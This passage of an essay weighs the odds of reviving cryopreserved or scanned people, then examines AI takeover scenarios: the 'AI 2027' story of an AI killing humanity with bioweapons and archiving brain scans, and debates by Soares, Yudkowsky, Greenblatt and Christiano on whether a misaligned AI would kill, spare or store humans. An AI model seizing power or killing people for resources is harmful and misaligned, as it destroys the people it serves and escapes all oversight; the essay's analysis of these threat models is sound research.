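The investment account held $18.9 million at the end of 2021, when Alcor had 189 clients in storage, or about $100,000 for each. A return of 2 per cent a year after inflation would provide about $2,000 a year per client. A year later the account had fallen by 13 per cent, to $16.4 million. An endowment can survive one such year, but a store meant to last for centuries will go through many.

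The trust also has a legal weakness. Its creators wanted the stored clients to be the beneficiaries, but named Alcor instead because the dead have no legal existence. If Alcor and the trustees both neglected their duty, no client could take them to court.

Alcor says it has never lost a client because relatives stopped paying. But Perry records that it lost a client it had frozen in 1990, after her will turned out to say that she did not want to be frozen. Her husband argued that she had revoked the will, but a court ordered her burial in 1994.

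Alcor has lasted 54 years, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about the next few centuries. A provider with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting that long. At 1 per cent a year the chance would be 58 per cent, and at 3 per cent it would be 19 per cent. Alcor is also a favourable example, because anyone looking for a long-lived provider will find one that has survived.

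### Stores that need no upkeep

Any tank that nobody refills will eventually warm up. The Southampton team's glass disc needs no refilling, and the team expects it to last for billions of years. If the chance of losing a disc were one in a million each year, the disc would have a 99.95 per cent chance of being intact after 500 years.

But a disc is useful only if someone finds it, recognizes that it holds data, builds an instrument that can read the marks, and works out what they mean. Even a short gap in technology can make data unreadable. In 1985 the magazine Cryonics lost 28 pages of an issue to a computer failure. Its editors, who rewrote the issue from scratch, joked that the pages were in the computer equivalent of suspension, still in existence but inaccessible without more advanced technology.

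A store that needs tending, such as a cryopreservation tank, could fail in any year, while the main uncertainty about a disc is whether anyone will ever find and read it. Suppose the tank has a 1 per cent risk of failure each year and the disc has a 10 per cent chance of ever being found and read. The tank would have better odds for about the first 230 years, and the disc would after that.

The disc holds only a genome, and adding a list of Ruth's synapses would require slicing her brain to scan it. A fixed brain kept whole needs more upkeep than a disc but less than a vitrified brain in a tank. It tolerates a period of warmth better than the vitrified brain, but Song and Dever warn that its fine molecular structure eventually breaks down unless someone keeps it cold.

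### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a store has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, whether by bankruptcy, war, neglect or anything else. Its chance of lasting *t* years is then 0.99ᵗ, which is 37 per cent for 100 years and 0.7 per cent for 500.

Take 40 per cent from the neuroscientists for the first condition and 37 per cent for a century of storage. Then guess 50 per cent that someone develops a suitable method by that time, and 50 per cent that a custodian uses it on Ruth:

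0.4 × 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04

Her chance of revival would be about 4 per cent.

The guess that a revival method will be developed has some support. The median neuroscientist in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey gave a 10 per cent chance that a human emulation would exist by 2075, 50 per cent by 2125 and 90 per cent by 2200. But the first emulation might come from an unusually well-preserved brain, and the method might not work on less well-preserved ones.

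Biological revival faces more obstacles. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics* expects every patient to need a separate protocol, because people die of many different causes. Merkle's molecular repair would be general enough to avoid this, but even if physics allows it, someone would have to build the machines and pay for what might be centuries of work.

The guess about the custodian has almost no support. Alcor's agreement for the second trust commits it to caring for clients until it may be possible to "repair and revive them", and both trusts can put limited funds into revival research. This stated purpose should raise the estimate somewhat. But revival could be expensive or illegal, and in a hundred years hardly anyone alive will have known Ruth. If the custodian were an AI, its decision would depend on motives that no trust agreement covers.

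### Which input matters most

Doubling any one of the four probabilities doubles the result, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. Each row of the table changes only one input.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Estimate | Optimistic value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the information was kept | 10% | 0.9% | 75% | 6.9% |
| Yearly chance of losing the store | 3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
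| Years in storage | 500 | 0.07% | 50 | 6.1% |
| Chance of a method | 10% | 0.7% | 90% | 6.6% |
| Chance the custodian uses it | 10% | 0.7% | 90% | 6.6% |

The length of storage changes the estimate most, by about ninetyfold, because the yearly risk compounds. This gives custodians a reason to spend money on reducing that risk, and clients a reason to care how quickly neuroscience advances. For someone whose brain stayed warm for a day after death, the first input could be close to zero, which would make the overall chance close to zero whatever the later inputs were.

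The 4 per cent estimate depends heavily on the values chosen. Assuming a century of storage, the chance is 55 per cent with the optimistic value in every other row and about one in 20,000 with the pessimistic values.

Assuming that revival would happen in exactly 100 years also distorts the estimate. If the method arrived sooner, the store would have had less time to fail, and if it arrived later, Ruth might still be in storage. A rough correction based on the neuroscientists' forecasts gives a method a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2075, 40 per cent in 2100 and 40 per cent in 2162, and ignores anything later. With the same 1 per cent yearly risk of failure, the store has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting until a method exists, compared with 18 per cent (0.37 × 0.5) in the first calculation. This raises Ruth's chance of revival from 4 per cent to 7 per cent.

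### How multiplying guesses can mislead

*Will Cryonics Work?* warns against treating related conditions as independent. If revival requires civilization to survive, the cryonics provider to survive, and somebody to have the resources for revival, each condition might be given a 50 per cent chance. But if the provider has survived, civilization has too, and the resources probably exist. If they exist nine times out of ten in that case, the chance of meeting all three conditions is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. Treating them as independent would give 12.5 per cent.

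The same applies to the four conditions for Ruth. If preserved brains keep memories, researchers are more likely to demonstrate this in animals. More people would then sign up and support the providers, and more money would go into revival. The later probabilities should therefore be higher if the first condition is known to hold than if it is still uncertain, so 50 per cent may be too low for both the method and the custodian.

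Splitting revival into more steps can also lower an estimate without adding any evidence, because few people will give an uncertain step a 99 per cent chance of going well. If they give each of ten steps 80 per cent, the product is 11 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 60 per cent, though most people would struggle to explain why a step should get one figure rather than the other.

Leaving out steps causes the opposite error. *Will Cryonics Work?* concludes that cryonics has at least an 85 per cent chance of success. It gets this figure by excluding futures in which civilization collapses and assuming that the preservation was good, that the technology arrives and that someone applies it. The main remaining risk is dementia. The essay states these assumptions, but the 85 per cent figure on its own leaves out most of what could go wrong.

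Using an average risk can also mislead over long periods. Suppose Ruth's store is equally likely to be good, with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, or bad, with one of 1.9 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent. After 500 years, the good store has a 61 per cent chance of being intact and the bad one has almost none, so the overall chance is about 30 per cent. Calculating with the average risk gives only 0.7 per cent. An estimate of survival over centuries therefore depends mainly on how likely the store is to be exceptionally safe, because nearly all the surviving stores will be of that kind.

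### Billions of people in one store

The physicians' survey compares its 25.5 per cent with cardiopulmonary resuscitation outside hospital, after which 22 per cent of patients survive to hospital admission. The survey acknowledges that the two figures describe different kinds of chance. If ambulance crews try to resuscitate a thousand people, about 220 will reach a ward alive. The 25.5 per cent mostly reflects the doctors' doubt about whether a well-preserved brain keeps a person's memories. If it does not, none of a thousand preserved people will come back with theirs.

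If a single store held all eight billion people now alive, and each had an independent 4 per cent chance of revival, about 320 million would return and the chance that nobody did would be practically zero. But they would share most of the risks, because they would all depend on the same preservation method, building, future technology and custodian's policy. If they shared every risk, there would be a 4 per cent chance that everyone returned, and otherwise nobody would. The expected number of revivals would still be 320 million, but the chance that anyone returned would fall from near certainty to 4 per cent.

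A real store would fall between these extremes, because some people would be better preserved than others. Those differences would affect how many people were revived if the shared conditions held, but no one would be revived if those conditions failed.

The same effect occurred on a small scale at Chatsworth, where everyone in a capsule thawed when it failed. Cryonics is still concentrated. Alcor's 189 clients and the 264 that the Cryonics Institute (2024) reported make up more than half of the 740 people whom KrioRus counted worldwide. Pooling money protects a client from running out of funds, but one financial failure could then affect every client of that provider.

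Using several stores helps if they are independent. If each store has a 1 per cent yearly risk of being lost, the chance that at least one survives a century is 37 per cent with one store, 60 with two, 75 with three and 90 with five. A body can be in only one place, so dividing people among five stores would leave each person's chance at 37 per cent but make it much more likely that somebody's body lasted. Genome sequences, brain scans and cells grown in culture can be kept in all five, which would improve the chance for every person they came from. Five stores under one custodian would help much less, because the custodian could close them all at once.

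Perfect storage would raise Ruth's chance from 4 per cent to 10, but it would not remove the other shared doubts. Any further improvement would have to come from better preservation, a method of revival, or a custodian willing to use that method.

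## Stored humans as an outcome of an AI takeover

Unlike a cryonics provider, an AI that took power from humans would not have promised to try to revive anyone. But it would control every existing store and could make a much larger one from the people then alive. Writers on AI risk argue about whether such an AI would kill everyone, and storage complicates that argument because an AI might kill people and still keep enough of each person to revive them.

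*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, describes an archive-only outcome in one of its two endings. In mid-2030, an AI called Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories. It releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival". Five years later, the genomes and scans in a memory bank are all that remains of humanity. According to a footnote, arguably "only a few people actually died".

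### Reasons to keep a record of people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains why an AI with no concern for people would destroy them. It could use the energy in the biosphere, it could block the sunlight by surrounding the sun with collectors, and it would have reason to stop humans from building a rival AI. These reasons don't apply to records such as brain scans, which don't need sunlight and can't build anything. An AI could therefore kill everyone for these reasons and still keep the data if it had a use for the data.

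The most obvious use for stored humans is research. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 serves an earlier AI, Agent-4, which has strong drives to do research and gain knowledge, and which cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. People who study insects do preserve them, but usually as dead specimens. A commenter on Soares's essay argues that an AI seeking as much information as possible about people would plausibly scan them destructively, and would leave them free only if it wanted to know how they behave without restrictions and could not simulate them well enough. The research might also need only a few thousand brains, in which case most people would not be in the archive.

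Another possible use is trade. Soares agrees it is plausible that an AI "saves our brain-states and sells them to alien trading partners". The AI could keep the data without knowing of any buyer, in case one turned up. *AI 2027* mentions theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years, so a sale might be tens of millions of years away.

Some writers also consider acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts the other will reciprocate. For example, a civilization that had kept control of its AIs might reward AIs elsewhere for sparing their makers. Soares says one theory of this kind has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely.

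The AI might also care slightly about people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they doubt exist. Christiano thinks an AI might plausibly care enough about the civilization that created it to spend a similar share of its resources on it.

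Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight concern for people. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans would probably want to change them too. Or it might decide that it could spare little matter for them, digitize their brains and leave them in a simulated world, where the first to master the system would become permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of how slight concern could go wrong, not as predictions.

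*AI 2027* describes a similar distortion. Besides keeping the archive, the AI breeds human-like creatures that differ from humans as corgis differ from wolves. They sit in offices all day approving of its work, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how deadly it would be if misaligned AIs, whose behaviour goes badly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He expects about 50 per cent of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

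| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys the human habitat | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Killing people helps the AI win or keep power | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

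The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds another 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to about half.

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion depends on how few resources an AI would need to spare people. An AI that ignored them might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. But he thinks keeping humans alive would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive could be enough for it to spare them. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive, whether from its own preferences or from trade, and a 20 per cent chance that a weak motive fails. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about 70 per cent.

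A weak motive could fail if the AI were so impatient that it would lose a great deal from a month's delay, or if several AIs were competing and any one that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources. The AI might also never act on the motive. Greenblatt notes that human organizations almost never manage to carry out tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. He gives a 30 per cent chance to a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of these problems. For these reasons, he lowers the 20 per cent to about 15.

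The 85 per cent estimate is the weakest input. A reader who commented on the Redwood Research notes accepted the structure of the argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little, mostly because of possible aliens. With that range, the chance that a weak motive would be both present and sufficient falls to about one in ten. No one has evidence about a superintelligent AI's motives that could settle which estimate is closer.

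### How the definitions treat people in storage

Greenblatt does not separately estimate the chance of an archive-only outcome. How much of that chance his two headline figures include depends on how he defines death and extinction.

He counts an upload made without consent as a death "insofar as the person wouldn't be fine with this on reflection". This includes people who would object to what happens to them after the upload. For extinction, he requires that "literally every human in this universe is dead" within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He sets aside any humans the AI might later create who do not derive from people now living.

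Suppose an AI destructively scans everyone and never runs the scans. Greenblatt describes uploading as "digitizing and emulating someone's brain", so the exception for acceptable uploads does not seem to cover these people, who were never emulated. Their bodies are gone and their minds are not running, so the natural reading is that they are dead and humanity is extinct.

The definitions are less clear about people whom a custodian revives after 300 years. In a comment on Soares's 2023 essay, Greenblatt said that "kill" did not include cases where "the AI cryonically preserves everyone's brains and then revives people later". He gave no deadline for the revival, so by his definition an AI that revived everyone after 400 years would not have killed them. But someone checking at year 300 would find no human living or running, and would have to either call humanity extinct or wait to see what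 the custodian did. The permanence test for death has the same problem.

| What the AI does with everyone | Have they died? | Is humanity extinct? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them alive in shelters | No | No |
| Scans them and soon runs the scans, which they would accept on reflection | No | No |
| Scans them and soon runs the scans, which they would reject on reflection | Yes | Yes |
| Scans them and never runs the scans | Yes, on the natural reading | Yes |
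| Freezes or scans them and first revives them after 300 years | No, if later revival counts | Yes, if judged at year 300 |

Nearly all revivals by alien buyers would fall in the last row, since a buyer might be tens of millions of years away. At the other extreme, an AI could scan eight billion people and run only one, who was content with it. Under these definitions, the AI would not have caused extinction, though everyone else would count as dead.

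Consent is also hard to judge. A custodian cannot ask a stored person to reflect without running the scan, though it might predict the answer. An AI could offer people a choice between death, a bare shelter and a luxurious life as an upload. Most might choose the upload, but critics of Greenblatt's approach doubt that this counts as consent. Greenblatt concedes that some of these cases are messy but thinks treating every upload without informed consent as a death would barely change his numbers.

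### Whether storage needs a caveat

Soares does not think these possibilities should change how anyone describes the danger. He told Greenblatt that most versions would involve a step most people would call death. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gives the example of a fire that consumes the bodies of "you and all your loved ones". He accepts that exotic afterlives, including restoration by aliens, are at least plausible, but does not feel obliged to mention them whenever he warns that people will die.

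Soares also raises doubts about what a sale to aliens would preserve. The AI might sell several copies of the same person. The buyer might wait billions of years before running a copy in a zoo, or might alter the person's mind before running it. He regards these questions as a side issue.

Others think the caveat matters. When people debated MIRI's communications strategy in 2024, critics said that anyone who claims AIs will kill literally everyone should be ready to defend that claim. If MIRI could not, potential allies would have to distance themselves from it. Defenders replied that most people would see no important difference between being killed and being kept as a brain scan that might be treated cruelly. The critics answered that they had in mind living people with decent lives, perhaps with a solar system of their own, rather than brain scans stored until someone buys them.

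Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, made a related objection to Soares in 2023. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die would be deceptive if it were false. He compared this to climate activists falsely saying that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

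If an AI poisons a woman and scans her brain afterwards, "killed" is an ordinary description of what happened to her, so Soares can reasonably leave out the scan. But anyone who warns that everyone will die still has to defend that claim against the possibility that the AI leaves many people alive. Greenblatt himself doubts that settling this question should change what most people do about AI, since even a takeover that spared everyone would leave humans powerless.

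*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll from December 2025, illustrates how unsettled the meaning of "doom" is. It asked readers for the mildest outcome they would call doom. One option was an AI that froze humanity while its industry overheated the Earth, then thawed everyone once the planet had recovered. The poll's author thought nearly everyone would still call this doom. Only 21 people answered, and about 80 per cent did not count losing control to an AI as doom. The summary gives no separate figure for the freezing option, so it does not show whether the author was right.

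### What it costs to keep people alive

Much of the dispute about storage concerns its price. Greenblatt and Christiano think an AI willing to keep people's brain data could keep the people alive for little more. Their argument has several steps:

1. A patient AI compares any cost with everything it could ever reach. Galaxies are receding, so a delay in setting out puts some of them permanently out of range. This makes delay the main cost of sparing people.
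2. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Greenblatt expects this to take less than a month, and very probably less than a year.
3. After that, people would cost almost nothing. One proposal is a space station with an apartment for everyone, which would need about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, or a billionth of the Earth.
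4. Scanning everyone before they died would also cause a delay, because the AI would have to round people up for that too.

Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would take under a billionth of long-run resources, and keeping them as uploads perhaps a trillionth. Living people would then require up to about a thousand times more than uploads, but he has also said that the two might require the same amount. Estimates for living people alone vary nearly as much. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. *Quick polls on AGI doom* estimates that a month's delay would lose the AI about a trillionth of the value it could obtain, which would put living people level with Greenblatt's estimate for uploads.

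Storage would use little of the material available to an AI that is taking planets apart. At 1.8 petabytes each, lists of the synapses in eight billion brains would take up about 14 yottabytes (14 trillion terabytes) and fill about 40 billion of the Southampton team's largest glass discs.

One objection is that a tiny fraction of a very large total can still be a lot. If the AI could reach a billion galaxies, giving up one billionth of its resources to spare people would mean giving up a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. An AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it and still prefer the galaxy. Critics compare this to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who buys only peaches instead of spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up this kind of fraction, however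 large the amount. He adds that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

The objection also counts against the idea that an AI would scan everyone out of slight concern for them. If the scans took a trillionth of its resources, that would be a thousandth of a galaxy, or about a hundred million stars. An AI that thought like the shopper would give up that much only if it expected the data to be useful, and it might then look for something that used fewer resources, such as keeping genomes and a sample of brains.

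### Killing first and scanning afterwards

The comparison changes if the AI has not yet secured its power. Greenblatt assumes that the AI must avoid killing people during the takeover, whether it later keeps them alive or uploads them. *AI 2027* describes an easier sequence, in which the AI kills people first and scans them afterwards. Keeping people alive during the takeover might increase the AI's risk of losing, and Greenblatt agrees that an AI with a very weak motive would not accept much risk. That motive might still be enough for it to collect the bodies.

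Such an archive could be in poor condition. With pigs, Nectome had only about 14 minutes after cardiac arrest to start preserving the brain. Consensus-1's weapons kill billions of people within hours, so its robots would have to reach each body very quickly or scan tissue that had already decayed. A superintelligent AI might recover more from damaged tissue than Nectome can, but it could not recover information that had been destroyed. To get good scans, it would have to take people alive or fix their brains at the moment of death, and it would then lose much of the advantage of killing them first. Genomes would survive better, because most types of cell hold a copy.

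Some people who expect the AI to preserve humans think that scanning them would take too many resources at first. The AI would therefore have to keep people alive until its industry had grown, and by then it would have little need for their atoms. A sceptic can reply that the AI could freeze or chemically fix their bodies in the meantime, which would take few resources. The archive would then start as a cryonics store and later become a set of scans.

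### Whether the AI wants people or information

A low price for living people does not by itself mean that the AI would keep them. Suppose an AI values keeping living people at *L* and keeping only their data at *D*, each measured as the share of its resources it would give up. If these cost *c*ᴸ and *c*ᴰ, it prefers living people only when

*L* − *D* > *c*ᴸ − *c*ᴰ

The right-hand side is about a billionth if Greenblatt's figures are used as upper limits. He and Christiano argue that it is tiny. People who expect an archive can agree and still argue that the left-hand side is zero.

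One argument holds that an AI that wanted only information about humans could kill everyone, keep their genomes and connectomes in cold storage, and lose nothing, because it could recreate people if it ever needed them. Similarly, a person might not mind wiping out a species of bacteria if anything useful about it could be rediscovered. On this view, the AI would choose the archive even if keeping people alive took only slightly more resources.

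An AI that respected what people wanted would value their data much less than the people themselves. Most people do not want to be killed and scanned, and if they regard the scan as death, the AI would have failed to give them what they wanted. *D* might then be close to zero, and the AI would keep them alive whenever *L* was greater than the value of the resources required. An AI with a weaker concern, worth less than a billionth but more than a trillionth, might settle for uploads. If it cared about the people themselves, it would have a reason to run the uploads as well as store them.

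Whether trade would favor stored or living humans depends on what the buyer wants. An alien collector might accept data. A buyer who wanted humans to survive might pay more for living people, and would probably want them to have decent lives. An AI might also spare its makers to show other civilizations that it could be trusted with weaker parties. An archive would be poor evidence of this, since it would show that the AI had killed its makers. Living people would be better evidence, provided that distant observers could tell whether the AI was treating them well.

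The case for an archive assumes that an AI able to scan people would value them mainly as a source of information, or that its buyers would. The case for keeping people alive assumes that the AI is patient, secure enough not to need mass killing, and concerned with people's actual wishes. Once the AI has secured its power, the last assumption matters most, because an AI without that concern would choose the archive even if keeping people alive took only slightly more resources. Greenblatt thinks respect for the wishes of existing intelligent beings is a fairly natural preference, since humans have some of it. His critics think AIs are unlikely to acquire it by accident. Some argue that anyone who knew how to build an AI with that preference would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

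## Whether an option of revival is better than extinction

Suppose an AI, a war or a disease could leave humanity in any of four conditions:

- A living population. People go on running their own affairs and having children.
- An archive with revival planned. Nobody is alive, but everyone is in storage and the custodian has committed itself to reviving them.
- An archive with revival merely possible. Everyone is in storage, and the custodian has committed itself to nothing.
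- Total destruction. Nobody is alive and nothing is in storage.

Hardly anyone would rank an archive above the living population, but people disagree about how far apart the other three outcomes are and whether destruction is always the worst.

### Expected value

The simplest case for the archive multiplies the chance of revival by the value of the lives that would follow. Suppose the living population has a value of 100, destruction has a value of 0, and revived people would do as well as living ones. Ruth's chance of revival was about 4 per cent on illustrative figures, so an archive with revival merely possible scores 4. Planned revival removes the doubt about the custodian. If the store also never fails and a method is certain to arrive, the remaining doubt is whether the brains have kept their memories. The median neuroscientist put the chance that they have at about 40 per cent, so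 planned revival scores 40.

On these figures, the largest drop is 60 points, from the living population to a planned revival. The smallest is 4 points, from possible revival to destruction. But even possible revival would bring back 320 million people on average, so someone who reasons this way should prefer the archive to destruction whenever revival would, on average, be good for the people it brought back.

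### Keeping the option open

An archive may also be worth keeping because its custodian could learn more before deciding what to do with it. Economists developed this argument for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop land when development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, define option value as the gain from keeping the choice open while learning about benefits that development would rule out. Many economists call this quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

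Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for a choice over two periods. To apply it to an archive, let *R* be the uncertain benefit of reviving the people in it, and count never reviving them as 0:

option value = E[max(*R*, 0)] − max(E[*R*], 0)

Averaged over everything that might happen, a custodian who finds out what revival would be like before choosing does at least as well as the best a custodian could do by choosing today. Even a custodian who learns nothing useful can still do what it would have done today.

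Suppose revival would be worth 100 if the future suits the people in storage and −150 if they would suffer in it, and the two are equally likely. Reviving them today has an average value of −25, so a custodian forced to choose now should leave them frozen for good, which is worth 0. A custodian that can wait to find out which future it faces will revive them only in the good one, so the option is worth 50 on average. Emptying the tanks would lose that value. If the store had only a 37 per cent chance of lasting until the custodian found out, the option would still be worth 18.5.

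Fisher stresses that such an option has value only if the decision maker learns something and stays free to act on it. A glass disc in a salt cave has no value of this kind unless somebody finds it, because until then nobody is learning anything. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption may fail for preserved brains, because a custodian may have to slice some of them to find out whether they hold memories. If so, the custodian would learn nothing by waiting, and option value would be no reason to leave every brain untouched.

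Option value favours a living population more strongly than an archive, because living people can build an archive whenever they choose, while revival from an archive may never happen. It is therefore a good reason to save an archive from destruction but a bad reason to accept one in place of people.

Fisher and Krutilla, writing about endangered species, describe a perennial wild relative of corn found in a part of Mexico slated for development. A hybrid that farmers did not have to replant might have saved American agriculture about $4 billion a year. Frozen seeds would keep that possibility open, but they would not help maintain soil, fresh water and climate, as species do in living ecosystems. Freezing people would likewise preserve their possible future uses, but they would stop doing anything for one another.

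### Who holds the option

Fisher compares option value to a call option in finance, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. In an archive, the custodian holds the option, and the people in storage are more like the share than the holder.

This matters because the custodian may want something other than what is good for them. In the example above, let *g* be the chance that the custodian revives people in the good future, and *b* the chance that it revives them in the bad one. The expected value to the people themselves is

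0.5 × 100*g* − 0.5 × 150*b* = 50*g* − 75*b*

A custodian acting for the frozen people has *g* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives 50. One that wants research subjects revives people in either future, which gives −25. Option value is provably never negative for whoever makes the choice, because that party can always decline to use the option, but the proof does not extend to the frozen people.

A plan for revival improves the position of preserved people if someone can enforce it. Cryonics clients in storage cannot go to court, and no court could compel an AI that had taken power. Revival would therefore depend on the AI remaining willing to carry out its plan.

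### What the people in storage lose

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that if death is bad for the person who dies, it must be because of the good life it takes away. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. Nagel observes that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and spending the next twenty years in a coma, then dying without waking. An archive that nobody ever opens is like that coma. The people stored in it experience nothing, so it is no better for them than destruction.

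Nagel thinks it would be inappropriate to pity people who were frozen and successfully revived, provided freezing did not shorten their conscious lives, since they would only have been "temporarily out of circulation". Three hundred years in storage might seem to them like a sudden break between one experience and the next.

How much someone loses by going into storage depends on what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes a common view that an event is bad for someone if it makes her life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been. Ruth was dying, so any chance of a good revival was a gain for her. A healthy woman of 30 might expect 50 more good years. If a custodian puts her in storage with a 4 per cent chance of getting those years back, her expected loss is 48 years.

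The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death harms no one, because only experiences are good or bad for us and the dead have none. If he was right, neither destruction nor an unopened archive is bad for the people who die, though dying may hurt them and a revival could bring them pleasure or pain. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that it is also good for us when our desires are fulfilled, even if we never find out. On this view, an unopened archive could be slightly better than destruction for a man who wanted his letters to outlast him, because the archive fulfills that desire.

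Planned revival also differs from merely possible revival in more than its likelihood. Nagel thinks that someone who breaks a deathbed promise injures the dead man. On this view, a custodian that promised revival and then let the tanks warm would injure the people in them in a way that a custodian that had promised nothing would not. Nagel leaves open how realistic a possibility must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. A custodian that could revive everyone tomorrow but chooses not to seems to deprive them of a great deal. It is much less clear that people lose anything further when an archive fails and nobody knew how to revive them.

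### The same people or new ones

Nagel writes that Beethoven's having no children cannot have been a misfortune for the children he never had. For the same reason, a file of genomes contains nobody waiting to benefit from revival. Reviving a cryopreserved woman could give her back some of what she lost, but growing a new woman from her skin cells could not, however good the new woman's life was.

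Ethical theories disagree about how much this matters. Person-affecting views judge an outcome by what it does for particular people, and in their strictest form they see no benefit in creating someone new. Total views add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose a custodian can open only one of two stores:

| Store | What the custodian would get from it | Good years lived | Good years for people who died |
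|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | The same million people, each living 100 more good years | 100 million | 100 million |
| Cells and genomes | Two million new people, each living 100 good years | 200 million | None |

A total view favours the cells and genomes, while a strict person-affecting view favours the brains. The total view would favour the cells and genomes even more if the people created from them could have children and the people revived from the brains could not.

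On total views, a planned revival can also be nearly as good as a living population. If humanity had a million years ahead of it, three centuries in storage would take up only 0.03 per cent of that time. The deaths of eight billion people would reduce the total value only slightly, provided that humans returned and flourished. Many people would regard that as an objection to total views.

On a total view, a custodian that could use the same resources to create equally happy minds of some other kind has little reason to open the archive. Some critics of cryonics make a similar point about a crowded future, where each revived person would take the place of someone new. The two outcomes would be equally good on a total view, but on a person-affecting view the new person's existence does not make up for the loss to the person who is not revived.

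Frozen embryos fall between cryopreserved people and stored genomes. Nagel says never being born is not a misfortune unless things can already be good or bad for an embryo. If they can, thawing an embryo could benefit someone who already exists.

### Self-government and culture

Some people care about whether humans control their own future as well as whether they live. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on* describes the usual argument for slowing AI down, in which radical disempowerment of the human species is an existential catastrophe, as extinction is. By that standard, an AI that revived all eight billion people but kept all the power would not have undone the catastrophe, because the people would be comfortable but dependent. The important distinction would then be between the living population and both kinds of archive, unless the plan included handing back control.

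The survival of a culture depends more on how the revival happens. If a custodian woke everyone together after a few centuries, they would still have their languages, trades and disputes, and much of life could resume. If it woke only a few hundred people, most languages would have no speakers. People who value an unbroken tradition for its own sake would count even the best of these revivals as a loss, because nobody would have practised the tradition for centuries.

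### Revival into a life worse than death

The people in an archive can be harmed only once someone opens it. A custodian might then revive them for experiments or sell them to a buyer with its own plans for them. If it ran them as emulations, it could make many copies and keep them running for as long as it liked, and the people might have no way to end their lives.

The archive is better than destruction only if the chance of a good revival multiplied by its value exceeds the chance of a bad revival multiplied by its badness. Nobody has a sound way of estimating either chance, but if they were 4 per cent and 0.1 per cent, destruction would be better only if a bad revival were more than 40 times as bad as a good one was good. That may be hard to imagine with ordinary human lives, but it is easier with copied emulations.

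Advocates of brain preservation sometimes reply that a cruel AI could create new minds to torture, so preserving people adds no victims. That may be correct on a total view, if the AI would torture the same number of minds either way. But the reply offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to be preserved, because without the archive the victims would be other people.

Nectome will accept instructions to cremate a client if world events cross a threshold the client has set. This gives the client some control over whether revival stays possible, but only if the staff see the danger coming and are still free to act. In a fast takeover, they might not be.

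A person who is very afraid of a bad revival can therefore reasonably prefer destruction to an archive in unknown hands.

### Where the break lies

The views divide the four outcomes in different places:

| View | Where the largest break lies | Whether new people from genomes would help |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation account | Between people who get their lives back and people who do not | No, because they had lost nothing |
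| Strict person-affecting | In the same place | No |
| Total | Between futures with many good lives and futures with few | Yes, as much as reviving the same people |
| Self-government | Between a population that rules itself and every other outcome | Only if they came to rule themselves |
| Continuity of culture | Between a living population and any archive | Only if they took up the old culture |

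For the people who would have to go into storage, the most important distinction seems to be between remaining a living population and every other outcome, because any other outcome would take away the lives they have and their say in what happens next. A planned revival could make up for much of this loss if it were likely to work, brought back most of the people and returned control to them. A merely possible revival is much closer to destruction. It is better than destruction if the custodian cares about the people it holds, and may be worse if it does not.

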